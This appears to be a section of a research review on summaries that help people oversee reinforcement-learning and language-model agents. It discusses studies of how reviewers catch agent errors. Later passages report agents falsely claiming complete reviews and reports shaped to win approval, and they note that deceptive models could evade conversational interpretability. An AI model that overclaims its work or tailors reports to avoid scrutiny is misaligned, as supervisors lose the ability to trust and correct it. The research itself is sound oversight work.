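4. **Choose a version.** The model writes several candidates, and another program converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SySLLM picks a candidate at a middling distance from the average. Candidates close to the average tend to be vague, while those far from it contain details that apply only in particular situations.

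One agent in the unlocking task could see only the squares around it. SySLLM reported that the agent went forward until it met an obstacle and followed the wall on its right. Someone watching clips might see many examples of this behaviour without recognising the rule.

The fourth step doesn't check that the chosen summary is true. If most of the candidates contain the same mistake, the final summary probably will too.

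To measure accuracy, Admoni and colleagues recruited graduate students who train agents of this kind. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote summaries, following the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split the summaries into single claims and gave one point for a match and half a point for a partial match. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' claims. The experts also judged the SySLLM claims that they had not made themselves, and by the same scoring 84% of SySLLM's claims were correct.

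This check caught some invented claims. For example, all three experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Admoni and colleagues describe invented content as minimal, but a score of 84% is not very reassuring for a supervisor. At that rate, a summary with 12 claims would contain about two false ones or four that were only half right, and the supervisor would not know which.

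The experts could also be wrong, because they had seen only two minutes of behaviour. They might have rejected a true claim about something rare, or accepted a false one that happened to fit the video.

The researchers also compared claims with performance statistics, which is a weaker check. They cited the door-unlocking agent's 93% success rate to support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent that searched differently could succeed just as often. Another claim, that this agent finished efficiently with almost the maximum reward, describes a typical run but leaves out the 7% in which it never unlocked the door.

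In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% thought that the written summaries gave a better understanding of an agent's behaviour than a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video did. But the text gave no significant advantage when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports p-values of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39 for the three agents. For the agent with limited sight, people who had read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

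One participant liked the fact that the text explained why an agent seemed to turn at random. But the language model had no access to the agent's network or Q-values. Its explanation was a guess based on the agent's behaviour, like the guess a person might make from watching clips. Reward bars, in contrast, show the numbers that determine the agent's choice. A plausible guess could do harm if it stopped a supervisor from investigating a strange turn that was really a fault. (When a language-model agent reports on its own work, there is the further problem that the writer is also the subject.)

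The 2025 version suggests pairing each claim with clips that illustrate it, so that readers can check the text against the agent's real behaviour. This would expose a claim that no clip supports, but not one that is true only some of the time, because the system could pick the clips that fit. It would be better to also search for clips that contradict the claim.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) uses text that is easier to check. A language model interprets the user's question, and the system answers by listing the conditions associated with each action. The system then scores the answer by how well it represents the recorded data and the task.

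### Describing the agent's design

A written summary can also come from the program that makes the agent's decisions. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), people without technical training teach a simulated racing car by driving it and giving instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turns the instructions into a program by listing the relevant features, describing the strategy in English, planning the calculations and then writing the code. The system shows the user the English description as a summary of the car's strategy.

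This description is more closely connected to the agent's decisions than one based on watching the agent, because the language model writes the code to match the description. But it mostly covers the structure of the policy, and the car later learns many of the numbers from the user's driving.

In a simple example, the car is travelling at 40 and its desired speed is 60. It multiplies the difference of 20 by 0.01 and sets the accelerator to 0.2. From the description, the user could learn that the car accelerates more when it is further below its desired speed. She might not learn what that speed is after training, or how hard the car accelerates. To find out, she can choose a starting position and watch the car drive.

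Zhu and colleagues tested InterPReT with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. The comparison group could only give demonstrations, which were used to train a standard neural network. People who used InterPReT produced more robust policies and did not find the system less usable. The study doesn't show whether the written summaries helped, because the groups also differed in whether they could give instructions and in the kind of policy they trained.

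### Letting people ask for clips

A user who doubts a written claim, or wonders about something the summary left out, needs a way to check the agent's behaviour herself. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets her search for clips by choosing from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The system translates her choices into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded behaviour for matches.

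If the delivery robot had such a system, its supervisor could ask for clips in which it starts at a red light and reaches the other side before the light changes:

$$(\text{at the light} \wedge \text{red}) \wedge X(\text{red} \;\, U \;\, \text{across})$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next moment", and U means "until". The system reads forwards through the recording to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts. A single result would show that the robot crosses on red.

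Amitai and colleagues chose menus because free-text requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were often too vague in early trials. The menus for a simulated car allow 30,000 queries. Forty people without training in logic tried the system, and the researchers analysed data from 38. These participants did better than chance on all six questions about what queries meant, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

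A second study tested whether queries help people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then started trying to hit other vehicles. They showed 13 graduate students two videos of this, told them what the fault was, and asked what triggered it. Eight students then investigated with ASQ-IT, and five with a list of 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

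Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. On a three-point scale, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS. Part of the fall is due to the scoring, because a first answer could score two for including the right trigger among several guesses, but the final answer had to be a single guess and could score only zero, one or three.

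With so few people, the numbers are only suggestive. The researchers' observations show more clearly how queries helped. ASQ-IT users could test a suspected trigger by asking for clips with it, and then for similar clips without it. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to come up, and three of them abandoned the correct trigger for a broader, only partly correct answer.

These students knew about the fault and had seen it happen. A supervisor of a new agent usually has neither advantage, and may never think to ask about the situation where the agent fails. Queries can also reinforce a wrong idea. One participant became more confident in a partly correct answer after finding clips that supported it.

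If no clips match a question, the user can't tell whether the behaviour never happens or the situation didn't come up in the recordings. The menus also limit what people can ask, because an expert chooses the terms in advance. For example, if the robot crosses on red only at night and the menus have no term for darkness, the user can find the crossings but can't search for their cause.

Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using queries to look more closely. Their study slightly supports this order, since four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the right trigger in their first guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. But all of them had seen the same two videos of the fault by then, so the difference may be chance. To find a fault that the agent's Q-values don't reveal, the user would need a list of dangerous situations made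 without relying on the agent, so that she could ask about each one.

### Explaining a team of agents

With several agents, a supervisor also needs to know which agent does what, and in what order. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined summaries of a team's tasks with answers to questions for centrally controlled teams. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extended this to teams whose members act separately, see only their own surroundings and have no shared clock.

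Suppose one rescue robot clears some rubble and another puts out a fire, and then the two lift a beam together. A third robot treats a casualty. Each of the first two robots has its own list of tasks in order, so the records show that they cleared the rubble and put out the fire before lifting the beam. But the records don't show whether the third robot treated the casualty before or after the other two lifted the beam.

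Boggess and colleagues represent the order of tasks as a *Hasse diagram*, a chart with arrows only between tasks whose order is known. To build it, their program goes through each robot's task list, adds any new tasks to the chart, and draws an arrow from each task to the next. It then removes arrows that repeat what a longer path already shows.

The program also uses these diagrams to answer three kinds of question: when the agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do afterwards. If the supervisor asks when the robots lift the beam, it might answer that they must first clear the rubble and put out the fire, and may also need to treat the casualty. The word "may" marks tasks whose order is unknown.

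"Must" also needs careful interpretation, because it describes what happened in the recorded runs. If the robots always put out the fire first, the answer will include the fire even if they could have lifted the beam without putting it out. This is fine for predicting what the team will do, but could mislead a supervisor who wants to change the order.

The diagrams are small. With nine robots and seven search-and-rescue tasks, each diagram had about eight tasks or starting points, compared with 534 points in a set of separate charts for the robots. But the charts covered 100 runs, while each diagram covered only one. All 100 diagrams were different, so a supervisor who saw only one would miss much of the variety between runs.

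In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. Each person used both the new summaries and a separate chart for each robot. The new summaries showed the three most common plans, a table of which robots did which tasks, and a list of rules about task order. People answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate charts (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness, even though they already knew their scores.

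In the second study, 21 people used the program's answers to predict what a team would do. They did much better on all three kinds of question (p ≤ 0.01 for each) than with a method that combined separate explanations for each robot. They also rated the program's answers higher on all seven measures, and the extra "may" conditions did not slow them down.

The size of this improvement probably depends on the older method used for comparison, which gave no uncertain conditions and could leave out tasks that robots shared. People who used it may therefore have lacked information they needed to answer. The study shows that people can use "may" conditions, but not how many they can handle. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions the program found were uncertain, so a supervisor would learn very little from them.

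## Summaries for people who supervise language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to decide what to do next and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. It can attempt almost any task someone can put into words, and it may work for hours before anyone looks at the result.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A supervisor who gives such an agent a 27-hour task gets back more than three working days' worth of skilled work,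 with an even chance that the agent has failed.

The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of the 27-hour figure could be from 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours of work is a lot to review. Automatic tests only partly solve the problem, because agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than when a program scores it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

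Many agents in use have much less freedom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent's success rate is also a poor guide to how much human review it will need. The paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but to reach the same reliability target, one needed review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

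Reviewing an agent's run can also take longer than the run itself. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents in their work. One had runs of 5 to 30 minutes and spent 30 minutes to an hour making sense of the results. Two others, whose runs could last more than 19 hours, spent two hours or more.

### What carries over from robots and games

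Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer database, and the agent merges 3,000 pairs of records overnight. The supervisor looks at 20 of them to decide whether to let the agent work on the supplier database next. In all 20 pairs, the two records have the same name and email address, so she expects the agent to merge only exact matches. But it also merged the records of a father and son who share an email address.

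Like someone who watches a few clips of a self-driving car, a person who supervises an agent has limited attention, generalises from what she sees, and needs to predict new cases. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. Wrong predictions can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what to leave out. That user may unintentionally send sensitive data to another company.

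Three things that the earlier methods relied on are missing, however, and researchers have had to find substitutes.

A program can list or sample a delivery robot's states and describe each one by a few features. But a language-model agent's state includes everything it has read so far, such as instructions, files, web pages and its own notes, so the same state rarely comes up twice. Researchers have therefore divided the agent's work into units that people recognise. Atlas, a system built by Suh and colleagues, shows a run as a tree of decisions. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn a run into a chart of operations, like those office workers use to automate tasks.

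A language-model agent has no Q-values whose gaps could identify critical states, because the model's probabilities for the next piece of text don't estimate how much reward each action will bring. CARL instead resamples an action and measures how much the outcome varies. Atlas shows, in a tree, the options that the agent considered but did not pursue. The runs in its user study had an average of 22.2 options that the agent put off and 6.2 that it ruled out. However, the tree can't show an option that the agent never considered, even if it was the best one.

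A language-model agent still has a policy in the formal sense, but its instructions and tools are part of the state, so a summary of what it does under one set of instructions may not apply under another. One response is to test the agent under several sets of instructions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, a study of how agents report their own work, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran each task 20 times per model, then ran the tasks again with instructions that either required or prohibited delegating to other agents. Agents read more of the material when they had to delegate.

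The more common response is to summarise a single run, which avoids any claim about other instructions. The purpose of the summary then changes from predicting what the agent would do to reporting what it did. The supervisor can learn from a summary of last night's run what happened to the customer records, but she still has to work out for herself what the agent would do with the suppliers.

### What people catch when they review a run

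People miss many errors even in short pieces of work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

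Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had run generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. In the database example, a generic check would be confirming that the merged file opens, while the useful test is to look for two people who share an email address.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show how much more checking people would need to do. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't, while their confidence hardly differed.

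Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Everyone got this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice alone.

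A good summary might show people which checks are worth making. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design one for Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They first watched 12 people use the ordinary display, which lists each step with short summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate of the child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

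The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people whether the agent's answers were correct. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
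|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants' written explanations are more revealing, and those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and then did a calculation without showing that one of the numbers was a guess.

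For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the specification with the full record of the run and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one.

The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so this small gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the old one. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface compared with 271 with the old. They were also more confident when they missed an error with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. With only 11 misses per interface, the size of this effect is very uncertain, but higher confidence in wrong answers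 is a serious drawback in a tool for oversight.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to it. The ticks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick.

Wu and colleagues had better results with their chart of operations. They asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review runs that contained errors, some caused by the user's prompt and others by the agent. People understood the runs better and detected more errors with the chart than in a prompt-only condition. Some of these errors were impossible to see in the final output, so any display of the process would have an advantage. People succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so the chart probably helped by giving them more to compare.

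Suh and colleagues tested Atlas by giving 14 researchers 20 minutes to review each of two agent runs, one in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat window. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. For making the agent's decisions clear, participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 and the standard workspace 3.8. They also reported a lower workload with Atlas. Both workspaces contained a record of the options the agent had dropped, but participants often couldn't find it in the chat.

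These results are ratings, and the study did not count how many of the agent's mistakes people found. Given the work of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a reviewer's feeling that she understands a run is weak evidence that she would notice a mistake in it. Making a run easier to search still has some value. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up facts about agents' runs in a new interface and in an existing dashboard. The new interface saved them 59 seconds per question about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds per question about what it had produced.

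All these studies concern what an agent has already done. None measured how well people could predict what it would do with a new task, but the supervisor of the database agent needs to make that prediction before she gives it the supplier records.

### An agent that teaches its supervisor

The supervisor could also ask the agent to explain itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, propose that a language model should actively help people understand it. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work, and researchers usually pursue it by examining a model's internal calculations. Kim and colleagues call a method *agentic interpretability* if it has three features:

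- The model takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion that the user hasn't asked about.
- The explanation develops over several turns of conversation.
- The model builds a picture of what the user knows and uses it to help her form a better picture of the model.

The database agent might begin by asking the supervisor which records she thinks it merges. If she says it merges only exact matches, it could show her the father and son's records, explain that it treats a shared email address as strong evidence, and ask her to predict what it would do with two branches of the same firm. It could then use her answer to decide what to explain next.

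This is close to the teaching loop of Lee and colleagues, with a language model in place of the particle filter. The agent can respond to a belief that nobody listed in advance, which removes one of the filter's main limits. However, the filter's estimate of the user is a set of numbers that anyone can inspect, while a language model's estimate may be only implicit in its responses and so harder to check.

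Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no information about the user has to guess what the user needs or explain everything at length. Like Lee and colleagues, they want to teach people things slightly beyond what they already understand, which requires knowing the learner. More broadly, they worry that people will understand less and less of what AI systems do as the systems improve. They see an opportunity to catch up while most models are still cooperative.

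The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples and reports no experiment. It cautions that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model is uncooperative or successfully deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, it suggests that examining a model's internals may be a better fit. Even a cooperative model may explain its behaviour wrongly, the paper adds, because models often can't identify its causes. A model's representation of the user may also change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

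Researchers could test a model that may be deceptive by questioning it while altering its internal calculations, then checking whether its explanations match the changes. A long conversation should also make a false account harder to keep up, because the model has more chances to contradict itself. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the contradiction. A company that uses an agent through a commercial service usually can't alter its internals, and the agent's supervisor can't know beforehand whether it is being cooperative.

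### Language models as judges of what people know

Agentic interpretability only works if the model's picture of the user is accurate, and there is little evidence on whether it would be. The BASIS benchmark suggested that models may not use what they can infer about a person's beliefs unless prompted to. A direct test would be to have the model predict the user's answer to each question before she gives it. Lee and colleagues checked their user model similarly, by comparing its predictions of which test scenes people would find difficult with how people actually did.

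Kim and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, that researchers could use language models in place of users while developing a method, because studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. They expect the models to give a useful early signal, but don't propose them as a replacement for the final test with people.

Results from simpler user models give some reason for caution about using a language model to stand in for a summary's reader. In the HIV task of Lage and colleagues, people gained much less from the copying-based summary than the copying model did. A language model might also be misleading because it can process every line of a summary without getting tired or bored, whereas participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study sometimes skipped screenshots when a claim had more than one.

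Researchers could check a stand-in by giving it the materials from a finished human study. If it resembled the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, it would miss about 60% of the silent defects and usually be confident when it did. It would also have difficulty with the same tasks as the participants, who fixed 75% of the silent defects in a billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. A stand-in that found nearly every defect would be a good reviewer, but it would not show which summaries help people.

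### Reports written to win approval

The main objection to fitting a summary to its reader is that a system that knows what she will understand may also know what she will accept. In the selection problem at the start, the user model M helps to find the summary T that gives the reader the most accurate picture of the agent. A system could use the same M to look for the summary she is most likely to approve:

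$$\max_{T} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^{*}\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{T} \; P(\text{approve} \mid T, M)$$

Only the first expression includes the agent's true policy π\*. In the second, accuracy matters only as far as the reader can detect and penalise inaccuracy.

Suppose the database agent could give either of two reports. In the first, it reports that it merged 3,000 pairs, 200 of them by guesswork, and shows three that look doubtful. In the second, it reports that it checked every pair and shows three perfect matches. Suppose also that supervisors approve the first report 60% of the time and the second 95% of the time, but those who read the first are much better at predicting what the agent will do next. If the company trains the agent on supervisors' approval, the agent will learn to write the second kind of report, even without any intention to deceive.

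People seem to reward the wrong qualities. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan described. Users also preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which affirmed them more than other people would in the same situation.

Agents' reports are already unreliable. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. The files were short enough for each model to read them all, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. A program then identified which files each agent had read from the record of its run. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

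Smyth and colleagues found that the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read every file. The researchers compared the reports with the record and didn't judge intent, so the results don't show that agents shape their claims to suit a reader.

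We therefore don't yet know whether a better user model would make reports more misleading. It plausibly could, because the model would learn which claims a particular supervisor never checks. There are three main ways to reduce this risk.

A model other than the agent can write the report from the record of the run, as a language model did for game-playing agents in SySLLM. This model has less incentive than the agent to make the work look finished, provided that nobody trains it on readers' approval. But the record includes the agent's commentary, which the summariser may repeat. Smyth and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

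An ordinary program can supply some facts without relying on any model's account. Smyth and colleagues' program could list the files the agent never opened. For the database agent, a similar program could count the merges and list those in which the names differed. It couldn't determine whether a particular merge was sensible, but the supervisor would find the father and son on its list.

Atlas and the interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues both link summaries to the underlying evidence. This makes false claims easier to expose, and the study by Wu and colleagues suggests that people who compare sources catch more errors. But in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, links did not increase the number of errors people caught. In their earlier study of the three kinds of summary, some people cited the presence of evidence as a reason for accepting a wrong answer. Links also work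 poorly for omissions, because there is nothing to link to when an agent never opened a file.

A company may not notice that its reviewers have stopped following the links. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of approvals looks the same whether the reviewer checked the work or approved it without checking. Planting known errors in a few runs, as researchers do in experiments, would show how many the reviewers catch.

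**Scoring by prediction.** A company can also judge a summary by how well readers predict behaviour they haven't seen. Kim and colleagues suggest this as a way to test whether someone has learned a concept from a model. The person sees a new input x, perhaps with the model's output y, and guesses the value of some property f. Her guess ĉ is then compared with the true value:

$$\hat{c} \;\; \text{compared with} \;\; c = f(x, y)$$

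For the database agent, x could be a new pair of records and c whether the agent merges them. The supervisor reads the report, predicts what the agent will do with 30 new pairs, and then sees what it does. If she is right about 19 of 20 exact matches but only four of ten pairs with a shared email address, she isn't ready to approve its work on the suppliers. A report that reassured her without helping her predict what the agent does would score poorly.

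The score depends on the questions, so someone other than the summariser should choose them and include rare cases. The agent may act differently each time. If it merges a certain kind of pair in 70% of runs, a supervisor who understands it perfectly can predict a single run correctly only 70% of the time. It would be fairer to ask her how often it merges such pairs. Changing the agent's instructions or tools would require a new test. Repeating a job that takes many hours would be expensive, so most questions would have to be about single decisions, with the agent restarted from a saved point in an earlier run.
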